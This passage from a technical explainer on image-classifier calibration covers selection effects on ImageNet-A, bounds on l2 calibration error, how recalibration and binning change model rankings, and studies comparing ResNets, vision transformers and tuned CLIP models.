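| 40 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 0.30 |
| 160 | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |

With 40 shared errors, the model is wrong on a fifth of the kept photographs, the same rate as on the whole pool, so the selection adds no gap between confidence and accuracy. With 200 shared errors, it is wrong on all of them, like ResNet-50. If a model is calibrated on the pool, the selection adds a gap equal to the increase in its error rate. In the second row, the error rate rises from 20% on the pool to 50% on the kept photographs, so the gap is 0.30.

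Most models also fail on most of the images that the filtering networks got wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that 801 of 962 models classify less than 30% of ImageNet-A correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with the same design as the filtering networks but different weights, and it classifies 2.17% correctly.

The overlap also varies with the model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary photographs were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with accuracy on the ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues attribute this change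 in slope to the filtering. The selection effect is therefore almost as strong for models at or below ResNet-50's level as for the filtering networks, and it weakens as models improve.

Language models show a similar pattern. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models in turn to filter easy examples out of test sets. On one set of sentence pairs, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after one of the strongest models was used as the filter. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter did especially badly, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. The study did not measure calibration, but when accuracy falls, a gap opens between confidence and accuracy unless confidence falls too. A hard set made with a different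 filter could therefore also rank models differently by calibration error.

They also found that filtering kept an unusually large share of examples whose labels people disagreed about. This is less of a risk for ImageNet-A, because the students chose clear photographs of single objects.

### Hard photographs turn up in real use too

A good reply to the selection argument is that people who rely on a classifier will sometimes show it a photograph like those in ImageNet-A, and when they do, they want low confidence. Good calibration on average doesn't help them if the model gives 95% confidence to an obviously wrong label.

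How well the reply works depends on whether the model could have noticed that the photograph was hard. Suppose a model classifies 9,900 ordinary photographs with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 2% accuracy. If it gives 90% confidence to all of them, it is nearly calibrated on the full set, where its accuracy is 89.1%. On the hard photographs alone, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.88.

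If the hard photographs have some recognizable feature, the model could learn to report 2% confidence for those and 90% for the rest, and it would be calibrated on both groups. The large error on the hard photographs would then indicate a real fault in the model. But if the model can't distinguish them from the rest, it can lower its confidence on the hard photographs only by lowering it on all of them. Reducing confidence to 50% would shrink the gap on the 100 hard photographs to 0.48 but create a gap of 0.40 on the 9,900 ordinary ones.

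Some of the mistakes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe look like the second case. Classifiers associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. In ordinary photographs a feeder is probably good evidence of a hummingbird, so a network that relies on feeders can be well calibrated until someone tests it on only the exceptions. The students' 90% accuracy shows that the photographs contain enough information for a better classifier, but not that a network which misses this information could detect that it is missing something.

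Lerch and colleagues' simulations fit this distinction. The dilemma appeared when outcomes were hard to predict, but when they were easy to predict, the ideal forecast scored best even on the selected cases. A classifier whose calibrated confidences are nearly always close to 0 or 1 is like the easy-to-predict case. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 5% confidence to half of a pool of images and 99% to the other half. Almost all of its errors then have 5% confidence, and its l2 calibration error on all its errors is only 0.11.

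Calibration error on ImageNet-A is best read as a stress test of how much confidence a model keeps when most of its answers are wrong. It should be compared with the model's calibration error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. Otherwise, a model that is less confident only on hard photographs looks the same as one that has low confidence on every photograph.

### The least the error can be

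On a set where accuracy is very low, most of the l2 calibration error comes from one simple difference. Let g be the gap at a given confidence level, accuracy minus confidence. Averaged over all the images, g equals the overall accuracy minus the mean confidence. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

(l2 calibration error)² = (accuracy − mean confidence)² + variance of g.

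A variance can't be negative, which gives a lower bound:

l2 calibration error ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|.

The binned plug-in estimate obeys the same bound when accuracy and mean confidence come from the same test images. The bound equals the estimate computed with a single bin for the whole test set. No other choice of bins gives a lower estimate, so the bound is useful when a paper doesn't specify its bins.

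If every image gets the same confidence, there is only one gap and the error is exactly equal to the bound. Here are three invented models of this kind:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | l2 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| B | 28% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| C | 28% | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The accuracies are roughly those of DenseNet-121 and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, on ImageNet-A. The confidences are made up for the illustration.

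Model B is right 14 times as often as model A, but its calibration error is larger because its confidence is 35 percentage points higher and its accuracy only 26 points higher. Model C has B's accuracy and A's confidence, and its calibration error is far lower than that of either model. Ranking by calibration error would put A ahead of B, even though A is wrong on 98% of the photographs.

The difference between B and C matters to anyone who has to act on such photographs. With the earlier cost of 3 for a wrong label and threshold of 2/3, someone applying the cost rule would accept all of model B's labels, at an average cost of 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 per photograph. They would send all of model A's and model C's photographs to a person, at a cost of 1 each, so A and C are equally useful here despite their different accuracies and calibration errors.

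Real models vary their confidence from image to image, which can raise the l2 calibration error above the bound but can't bring it below. The increase is often small on a hard set, because the model is overconfident on nearly all the images. For example, a model with the same averages as B could give half the images 95% confidence and be right on 40% of them, and give the other half 55% and be right on 16%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.55 and 0.39, and the l2 calibration error is 0.477, barely above the bound of 0.47.

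The bound also implies that a model with 2% accuracy on these images can have an l2 calibration error below 0.10 only if its mean confidence is below 12%.

### 200 classes instead of 1,000

A network trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 logits, but the photographs in ImageNet-A belong to only 200 classes. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) describes the usual solution, which is to measure accuracy on those 200 classes with all other outputs "effectively zeroed out". This description is specific enough for measuring accuracy, but calibration error depends on the exact procedure.

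If the softmax includes only the 200 logits, the probability of each remaining class k becomes

new p_k = old p_k / (sum of the old probabilities of the 200 classes).

Suppose that a photograph shows a dragonfly, and that the full softmax gives 50% to damselfly, which is not among the 200 classes. It gives 30% to dragonfly, 10% to mantis, 5% to other classes among the 200 and 5% to the rest. The 200 classes hold 45% of the probability in total, so dragonfly rises to 0.30 / 0.45 = 67%. Three ways of scoring the photograph give three different confidences:

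| Procedure | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over 1,000 classes, any class allowed | Damselfly (wrong) | 0.50 |
| Softmax over 1,000 classes, best of the 200 | Dragonfly (right) | 0.30 |
| Softmax over the 200 classes | Dragonfly (right) | 0.67 |

The last two procedures always predict the same class, so they give the same accuracy, but they can give very different calibration errors. If the network's original prediction is one of the 200 classes, dropping the other 800 logits never lowers its confidence. If the original prediction is one of the 800, the prediction changes and the confidence can rise or fall. For example, it would fall sharply if the network gave 90% to a class outside the 200 and spread most of the remaining 10% thinly over many others.

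There is a good argument for the softmax over 200 classes. This softmax divides each class's original probability by the sum of the 200 original probabilities, which is the standard way to update probabilities when the other classes are ruled out. If a model has full calibration, not just calibration of the top prediction, on photographs of all 1,000 classes, this division gives exactly the right probabilities when only the photographs that belong to the 200 classes are kept.

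A model whose top prediction is calibrated over 1,000 classes isn't guaranteed to stay calibrated when restricted to 200 of them, because its new confidence also depends on how it divided the rest of its probability. A recalibration method fitted to all 1,000 classes may therefore fit poorly on the 200. The comparison with ordinary photographs should use the same 200 classes and the same softmax, or some of the difference in calibration error will come from the procedure rather than the images.

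### ImageNet-O and the case where no label is right

Every photograph in ImageNet-A belongs to one of the 200 classes, so the best response is the right label with high confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet has a class for Triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus rex, so the best response to a photograph of a T. rex is low confidence in whatever label the classifier picks.

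The photographs come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the photographs that belonged to the usual 1,000 classes and ran a ResNet-50 on the rest. They kept those it assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand.

Calibration error is of little use on ImageNet-O alone. Accuracy is zero for every model, so the l2 calibration error is again the root mean squared confidence. It can't reach zero, because the largest of 200 probabilities that add up to one is at least 0.005. Mixing in ordinary photographs, as in the Outlier Exposure tests, makes the measure meaningful, but the result depends on the proportions. If a model is right on 90% of ordinary photographs, its mean confidence would have to match an accuracy of 75% on a mixture of 10,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 from ImageNet-O,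 but 45% on an even mixture.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead measure how well confidence separates the two kinds of photograph. They combine ImageNet-O with ImageNet's validation images of 200 known classes and flag photographs in order of increasing confidence. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that come from ImageNet-O, and recall is the share of ImageNet-O that has been flagged. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Suppose two of five photographs come from ImageNet-O and have the lowest and third-lowest confidence. Precision is 1 when the first of them is flagged and 2/3 when the second is, so the score is their average, about 0.83.

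The AUPR is 100% for a perfect separation and about 16.67% for random confidences, which is the share of ImageNet-O photographs in the combined set. Like the AURRA, the AUPR depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure overconfidence that affects all photographs alike.

ResNet-50 scores 16.2%, slightly worse than chance, partly because the photographs were selected for a ResNet-50's confidence about them. DeiT-base, which has a different design, reaches only 24.8%, and this is better evidence of a general weakness.

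The test also depends on the model having no "none of these" option. Basart points out that ImageNet has no background class, and that a model trained with one might assign the photographs to it. Training on ImageNet-22K would make the test trivial, because the model would already have learned the supposedly unknown objects.

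## How calibration and accuracy rankings differ on hard image sets

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated, that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and that calibration could deteriorate even as the error rate fell. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues trace the expectation that more accurate networks are usually worse calibrated mainly to that paper. If this were a general rule, ranking models by calibration error would roughly reverse their ranking by accuracy.

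On ImageNet-A, models that classify many more photographs correctly usually also have a lower calibration error, because an overconfident model's error on this set is close to its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The accuracy and calibration rankings differ more often on ordinary photographs, where some recent models are underconfident, and between models with nearly the same accuracy.

### Larger networks on ImageNet-A

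Deeper ResNets do slightly better on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.17% for ResNet-50, 4.72% for ResNet-101 and 6.05% for ResNet-152, where the number in each name is the number of layers. Adding squeeze-and-excitation, which lets a network strengthen or weaken each of its internal features depending on the whole image, raised ResNet-50 to 6.17% and ResNet-152 to 9.35%. The smallest DeiT vision transformer scored 7.25%, but the next size scored 19.1% and DeiT-base scored 28.2%, both much higher than any of these ResNets.

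The same paper plots the l2 calibration error and the AURRA against model size, and with and without squeeze-and-excitation. Like Basart's thesis, it gives these results only in charts. The accuracies alone still show that the calibration ranking could easily differ from the accuracy ranking.

If two networks are overconfident throughout, the more accurate one is usually better calibrated only if its lead in accuracy is larger than its lead in mean confidence. ResNet-152 is only 3.9 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50, so a modest rise in confidence would cancel the gain. DeiT-base leads by 26 points. The accuracy and calibration rankings are less likely to disagree when the difference in accuracy is larger.

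Low accuracy also limits the AURRA, the average accuracy as a classifier answers more and more images, starting with those it is most confident about. By the formula for the highest possible AURRA, ResNet-50 could score at most 10.5% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-152 at most 23%, even if their confidences perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones.

### A billion photographs from Instagram

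Orhan gives a table of l2 calibration errors on ImageNet-A for five versions of ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet. One version was trained only on ImageNet. Facebook trained the other four first on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels, and then on ImageNet. These four differ in width, the number after the multiplication sign in their names.

| Network | Instagram images | Accuracy | l2 calibration error | AURRA |
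|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×8 | No | 10.2% | 54.5% | 12.3% |
| 32×8 | Yes | 45.4% | 26.8% | 66.3% |
| 32×16 | Yes | 53.1% | 22.8% | 75.0% |
| 32×32 | Yes | 58.1% | 19.0% | 80.2% |
| 32×48 | Yes | 61.0% | 17.6% | 82.4% |

The networks rank in the same order in all three columns. The first two have the same design, so the difference between them comes from the training data. Training on the Instagram images raised accuracy by 35 points and halved the l2 calibration error. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, from 79.3% to 82.2%.

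The Instagram images may have improved the networks' calibration on hard photographs by bringing their accuracy closer to their confidence, rather than by lowering their confidence. The lower bound on the l2 calibration error means that a network's mean confidence is at most its accuracy plus its l2 error. That limit is 64.7% for the first network and 78.6% for the last. Overconfident models tend to be close to this limit on a hard set. If these networks were, their mean confidence rose by about 14 points from the first to the last, while their accuracy rose by 51.

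The AURRA measures more than accuracy. Given its accuracy, the first network could have scored from 10.2%, if it had the same confidence on every image, to 33.5%, if its confidence perfectly separated right predictions from wrong ones. Its score of 12.3% is only 9% of the way up that range, while the second network is 58% of the way up its own range and the last is 71%. The confidence of the network trained only on ImageNet barely helps identify which of its labels on these photographs are right, but the other networks' confidence is a useful guide.

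Some of this contrast probably comes from how ImageNet-A was made. The network without Instagram images was trained on the same pictures as the ResNet-50 networks used to select the photographs, so it is likely to share more of their mistakes.

Orhan doesn't specify the bins and refers to the ImageNet-A paper for the details, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain the order. With 100 predictions per bin, noise would add at most 0.0025 to the squared error. Subtracting 0.0025 from every network's squared error would lower the last two l2 errors only to about 18.3% and 16.9%.

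### Comparing whole families of models

Five related networks can't show whether the pattern is general. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families, where a family is a set of models with the same design in different sizes. Their main measure is the ECE, the l1 version of the calibration error, computed with 100 bins that each hold the same number of predictions.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found that the trend towards worse calibration had not continued. Three families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, including two from the 2017 study and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. One of the three, BiT, consists of ResNets trained on very large labelled collections. The others, ViT (a vision transformer) and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets depend on.

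The 2017 finding holds in a weaker form within model families. In most families, the larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs, at least after recalibration. Under distribution shift, the larger models were usually both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues first saw this on ImageNet-C, which contains the ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity. Classification error and calibration error generally rose with severity, but calibration error rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.

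For ImageNet-A, outputs were restricted to the set's 200 classes before anything was measured. The ECE scale on the charts runs up to 0.6 for ImageNet-A, compared with 0.14 for ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test images. Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on these shifted sets. The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ordinary photographs were also unbeaten on the shifted ones.

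The Instagram-trained ResNeXt family was an exception in this study, because its larger models were better calibrated even on ordinary photographs. Four of the five networks in Orhan's table belong to that family, so the perfect agreement between their accuracy and calibration rankings is weaker evidence about other models than it looks.

More training data doesn't reliably improve calibration either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. On ordinary photographs, more pretraining images consistently raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. This fits the idea that the Instagram images helped on ImageNet-A mainly by raising accuracy.

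### Bins can reverse the trend

The number of bins can change whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues tested recalibrated BiT models on 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and found that the more accurate models had higher ECE with 15 bins but lower ECE with 5,000.

The reason is sampling noise. With 5,000 bins, each bin holds eight photographs. If a perfectly calibrated model were right 70% of the time at every confidence level, noise alone would produce an l2 calibration error of about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8) = 0.16. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the error would be about 0.13. With 15 bins of 2,667 photographs, the two errors fall to 0.009 and 0.007, so noise gives the more accurate model little advantage.

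Below 50% accuracy, the effect reverses. A model with 28% accuracy has more noise in its bins than one with 2%, so using too many bins makes the more accurate model look worse calibrated. Noise adds little to a large calibration error, so the choice of bins is a minor problem for a badly overconfident model on ImageNet-A, but it can matter a lot for a model whose true calibration error is only 0.02 or 0.03.

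The version of the ECE used can change which model is best calibrated, so Minderer and colleagues plot accuracy and calibration error together. The choice of version rarely changes which models have no competitor that is both more accurate and better calibrated.

### Which model to choose when the rankings disagree

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether to use a more accurate model or a better calibrated one. They compared two BiT models. The larger model's error rate was 0.08 lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. As in the rule described earlier, they assigned one penalty to a wrong label and another to declining to answer. The larger model had the lower overall penalty at every ratio of penalties they tried, as long as the models declined no more than 70% of the images. They found the same for the other model families, and they advise choosing the most accurate model in this situation.

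The advice is sensible for those two models, since 0.08 is much larger than 0.009. But the comparison fixes the share of images on which a model declines to answer, so the result depends only on accuracy and the order of the confidences, as it does with the AURRA. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the harm miscalibration causes.

Calibration matters more when someone uses a fixed threshold, because miscalibration then changes how many labels they accept. In an earlier fixed-threshold example, the less accurate of two models was cheaper to use because the more accurate one was underconfident.

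### Newer models with too little confidence

Four years later, a smaller study, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), found that more accurate models were again not reliably better calibrated. It compared three older models with three newer ones. The older ones were ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design uses ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

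On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the photographs and had an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues report using 15 bins with equal counts in their results section, but describe equally spaced bins in their methods section. They found the same pattern with 25 and 50 bins and with the l2 version of ECE.

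This resembles the 2017 finding, except that the 2017 networks were overconfident, while ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident on ordinary photographs. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is 86.2% − 9.4% = 76.8%.

Distribution shift also affected the two groups differently. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, the newer models' ECE fell as the damage became more severe, even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-A, the older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same, except for ConvNeXt's, which fell slightly. Hekler and colleagues show the ImageNet-A results only as ECE charts.

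### How two errors can cancel

Distribution shift usually lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence. An underconfident model can therefore become better calibrated on harder photographs, while an overconfident model becomes more overconfident.

The table shows two hypothetical models. Each loses 10 points of accuracy and 7 points of confidence under the mild shift, and 50 and 35 points under the severe shift. If the gaps between a model's accuracy and confidence all have the same sign, its ECE is the absolute difference between its overall accuracy and its mean confidence.

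| Images | Underconfident model: accuracy, confidence | ECE | Overconfident model: accuracy, confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86%, 77% | 0.09 | 82%, 86% | 0.04 |
| Mild shift | 76%, 70% | 0.06 | 72%, 79% | 0.07 |
| Severe shift | 36%, 42% | 0.06 | 32%, 51% | 0.19 |

Both models respond to harder photographs in the same way, although the first model's ECE barely changes and the second's grows nearly fivefold. The ECEs differ because the first model starts with lower confidence, which makes its calibration worse on ordinary photographs but better on hard ones. A stable ECE is therefore not enough to show that a model is better at recognising hard photographs.

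The ImageNet-V2 results look mostly like this kind of cancellation, with the newer models starting on the opposite side of perfect calibration from the older ones. If the gaps within each model have the same sign, the change in ECE is the minimum amount by which confidence moved relative to accuracy. This minimum is 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The ranges overlap, so they don't clearly show that the newer models' confidence followed their accuracy more closely.

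ImageNet-A gives better evidence of a real improvement. According to Hekler and colleagues, ConvNeXt remains underconfident there, although its accuracy is far lower than on ordinary photographs. Since its ECE hardly changed, its mean confidence must have fallen nearly as much as its accuracy. Cancellation can't explain that, because it depends on confidence falling less than accuracy. More generally, their reliability diagrams show that confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models, but less in the newer ones.

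There are two reasons for caution. Hekler and colleagues don't say whether they restricted the outputs to ImageNet-A's 200 classes, and a softmax over all 1,000 classes often gives lower confidence. The newer models may also share fewer of ResNet-50's mistakes, in which case the way the photographs were selected would affect them less.

The advantage also seems to depend more on the training than on the design. Hekler and colleagues trained ConvNeXt, BEiT, ViT and ResNet further on 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions, then tested them on damaged images. Calibration error rose with the error rate for every design, including the two newer ones. They suggest that the good results on ImageNet came from training on vast numbers of similar pictures. However, they didn't vary the training data, the design and the training method separately, so the cause is still uncertain.

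One way to tell cancellation from better judgement is to report the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy on both the ordinary and the hard photographs. In the table above, the severe shift raises this difference by 0.15 for both models (from −0.09 to +0.06 and from +0.04 to +0.19), so they are equally insensitive to the harder images. Another way is to recalibrate both models on ordinary photographs first, so that they start with about the same signed difference.

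### Models that match pictures with text

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their accompanying text, and it can sort photographs into classes without training on labelled examples of them. It turns the photograph and a short sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the photograph's list is to each sentence's list. It multiplies these similarities by a constant and uses softmax to convert them into probabilities. Minderer and colleagues found that, for a model of its accuracy, CLIP was well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

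Developers can adapt CLIP with prompt tuning, which replaces the fixed words of the text prompt with numbers learned from a few labelled photographs. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) tested MaPLe, which tunes the image side of CLIP as well as the text side. On ImageNet-A, the tuned model had 68.3% accuracy and an ECE of 2.5%.

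That ECE is slightly lower than the same model's 3.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 3.9% on a set of sketches, so ImageNet-A is not an especially hard test of this model's calibration. This is probably because CLIP was trained on different data and shares fewer mistakes with ResNet-50, although Sharifdeen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The tuned CLIP model's ECE of 2.5% is an l1 error, while the figures for Orhan's networks are l2 errors, so they cannot be compared directly. But the squared l2 error is at most the l1 error, as noted earlier, so the CLIP model's l2 error on the same bins is at most about 16%. That is below the 17.6% of Orhan's best network. The tuned CLIP model is therefore better on both accuracy and l2 calibration error, unless differences in the bins account for the gap.

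The same paper also has a case where the rankings are exactly reversed. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested MaPLe on its own, two earlier methods for improving the calibration of tuned models (ZS-Norm and Penalty), and a new method of their own. Their method adds two terms to the training loss. One encourages clear and consistent differences between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and the other keeps the class descriptions close to their original arrangement in CLIP.

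| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 68.61% | 7.48% |
| ZS-Norm | 68.41% | 6.98% |
| MaPLe alone | 68.31% | 2.52% |
| New method | 67.86% | 2.21% |

The most accurate method has the highest ECE, and the least accurate has the lowest. But the accuracies differ by only 0.75 points. On 7,500 photographs, the standard error of an accuracy near 68% is about 0.54 points, so this order could easily be accidental. (The paper has separate tables for classes used in the tuning and for new classes. The figures for MaPLe alone on ImageNet-A are identical in both, which suggests that the two tables don't really cover different photographs.)

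The difference between ECEs of about 2.5% and 7% is much harder to attribute to chance. If the paper used the usual 15 bins, noise would give a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy an ECE of at most about 1.7%. We can therefore conclude little from the smaller difference between 2.52% and 2.21%.

### How closely the two orders agree

A rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. Rank the models by accuracy, with the highest first, and by calibration error, with the lowest first. If one order is the reverse of the other, the rank correlation is −1. With n models and no ties, it is

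1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For Orhan's five networks on ImageNet-A, the calibration and accuracy rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 1. Two random rankings of five models would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, but these five are closely related and one of them is far behind the others.

For the four versions of tuned CLIP on ImageNet-A, the differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120 / 60 = −1. The other test sets in the same table give very different values:

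| Test set | Spread of accuracies | Range of ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.75 points | 2.2% to 7.5% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 0.31 points | 3.9% to 4.6% | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.20 points | 3.1% to 3.6% | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 0.11 points | 2.1% to 7.3% | 0.95 |

The four methods have the same order by ECE on every set, but their order by accuracy changes because the accuracies are so close together. The correlation of −1 is therefore evidence that some training methods change calibration considerably while barely changing accuracy, not that improving accuracy worsens calibration on hard photographs.

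ConvNeXt and ViT are a more convincing example of accuracy and calibration rankings that disagree. On 45,000 ordinary photographs, their accuracies differ by 4.4 points, far more than chance would explain, and the more accurate model has more than twice the ECE of the other. With two models, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so the size of the differences is more informative than the coefficient.

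### What rests on the l1 version

Most of these studies report the ECE, which is the l1 version of the calibration error, and the l2 version might give a different order. Orhan's table uses the l2 version. Hekler and colleagues checked the l2 version on ordinary photographs, but their results for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A use only the l1 version, as do the figures for tuned CLIP on those sets. Minderer and colleagues repeated their main charts with the l2 version and found that their conclusions held, but those charts show models after recalibration. The published agreement between families on ImageNet-A for models without recalibration is also an l1 result.

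The l2 error and the ECE, which is the l1 error, differ proportionally more when the ECE is small relative to the spread of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The squared l2 error equals the squared ECE plus the variance of the gap sizes. Suppose the gap sizes have a standard deviation of 0.10. A badly overconfident model on ImageNet-A might have an ECE of 0.45, which gives a nearly identical l2 error of √(0.2025 + 0.01) = 0.46. A model with an ECE of 0.025 has an l2 error of about 0.10, four times its ECE.

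The l1 and l2 versions should agree about which models are far too confident on ImageNet-A, but they can easily disagree about models that are already well calibrated. For example, MaPLe alone has an ECE of 2.5% and Penalty has 7.5%, but MaPLe's l2 error could be as high as 16% and Penalty's as low as 7.5%. The changes of 0.02 to 0.05 on ImageNet-V2 are just as uncertain under the l2 version, because a small change in how unevenly the gaps are spread could outweigh them.

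## Comparing two models' confidence before and after recalibration

Recalibrating models after training can also change their calibration ranking. Anyone with some labelled images can do this, and the most common method, temperature scaling, fits a single number. Two models whose calibration errors differ widely before recalibration may hardly differ afterwards, and the one that had the higher error may now have the lower.

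### One number for all the logits

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

The photograph at the start had logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.3 for dog and 0.2 for fox. Three temperatures give these probabilities:

| T | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
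| 1 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Cat has the largest logit at every temperature, so the predicted class and the model's accuracy stay the same. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

The usual way to choose T is to take labelled images that the network did not train on and find the value that gives the lowest log loss. Suppose a network with three classes always gives its predicted class a logit of 2 and the other two a logit of 0. Its confidence is then 79% on every image. Suppose also that it is right on 60% of the images, and that the true class is equally likely to be either of the other two when it is wrong. At confidence c, the average log loss is

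−0.6 ln c − 0.4 ln((1 − c) / 2),

which is lowest at c = 0.6. To get there, exp(2/T) must equal 3, so T is 2 / ln 3, or 1.82.

A fairly small set of images is enough to fit one number. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, needs far more images. With 1,000 images and 100 bins, each bin's new confidence would be based on ten images. Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods by first fitting a smooth function, as scaling does, and then replacing each output with the average output in its bin. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, the combined method gave a per-class l2 calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning did.

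Recalibrating with a single number moves all the confidences in the same direction, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can also change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image now has the higher confidence. The AURRA depends on this order, so it can change even though accuracy stays the same.

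The phrase "after temperature scaling" is also somewhat ambiguous, because T depends on the loss used to fit it. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* points out that when a prediction is wrong, the usual log loss depends on the probability of the true class. Lowering this loss reduces the confidence in the wrong class only indirectly, and the scaled model usually remains overconfident. The paper instead treats the problem as a yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is right and fits T to the confidence alone, so a confident mistake pushes T up directly. The two fits agree in the three-class example above, but in general they give different temperatures for the same network.

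### Is it fair to rank models before the repair?

Ranking models before recalibration can look unfair because temperature scaling takes so little compute. If one network has a calibration error of 0.09 only because its logits are all too small, it seems odd to rank it below a network with an error of 0.04 that nobody can reduce. Ashukha and colleagues warned in 2020 that rankings might be unfair if the methods aren't recalibrated first.

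Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested how much recalibration changes the ranking of models. They took 6,466 convolutional networks with different layouts, all trained on CIFAR-10, and computed the ECE (the l1 version) before and after temperature scaling. They used a fifth of the test images for recalibration and the rest for measurement. With 15 bins, the Kendall rank correlation between the two orders, which compares the models two at a time, was 0.05. This means that about 52.5% of the pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected if the list were shuffled at random.

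Some of that shuffling is probably noise, because scaling removes most of the large errors and small errors are hard to rank with 8,000 images. Tao and colleagues also compared rankings made with different numbers of bins. Before scaling, the rankings from 15 and 100 bins had a correlation of 0.94. After scaling, that correlation was 0.45, and the correlation between 15 and 500 bins was only 0.09. If the scaled networks' ranking depends this much on the number of bins, it can't agree closely with any other ranking. The study shows that a raw ranking predicts the recalibrated one badly, but the recalibrated ranking may itself be unreliable.

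The argument for ranking models by their calibration error before recalibration is that users receive the raw confidence. Someone who downloads a model and has no labelled images of their own can't fit a temperature, and the developer may not have fitted one either. A calibration error that a temperature could correct therefore harms that user as much as any other calibration error.

Both rankings are legitimate. The raw error measures a model's calibration as delivered, while the recalibrated error measures the calibration a user could get by fitting a temperature to labelled images. But the recalibrated error applies only to images like those used to fit the temperature, and a user who needs reliable confidence on hard photographs may have no labelled examples of them.

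### Fitted on ordinary photographs, used on hard ones

Hekler and colleagues recalibrated their older and newer models on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images and tested them on the rest. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE, measured with 15 bins, from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt's ECE therefore went from more than twice ViT's to slightly below it.

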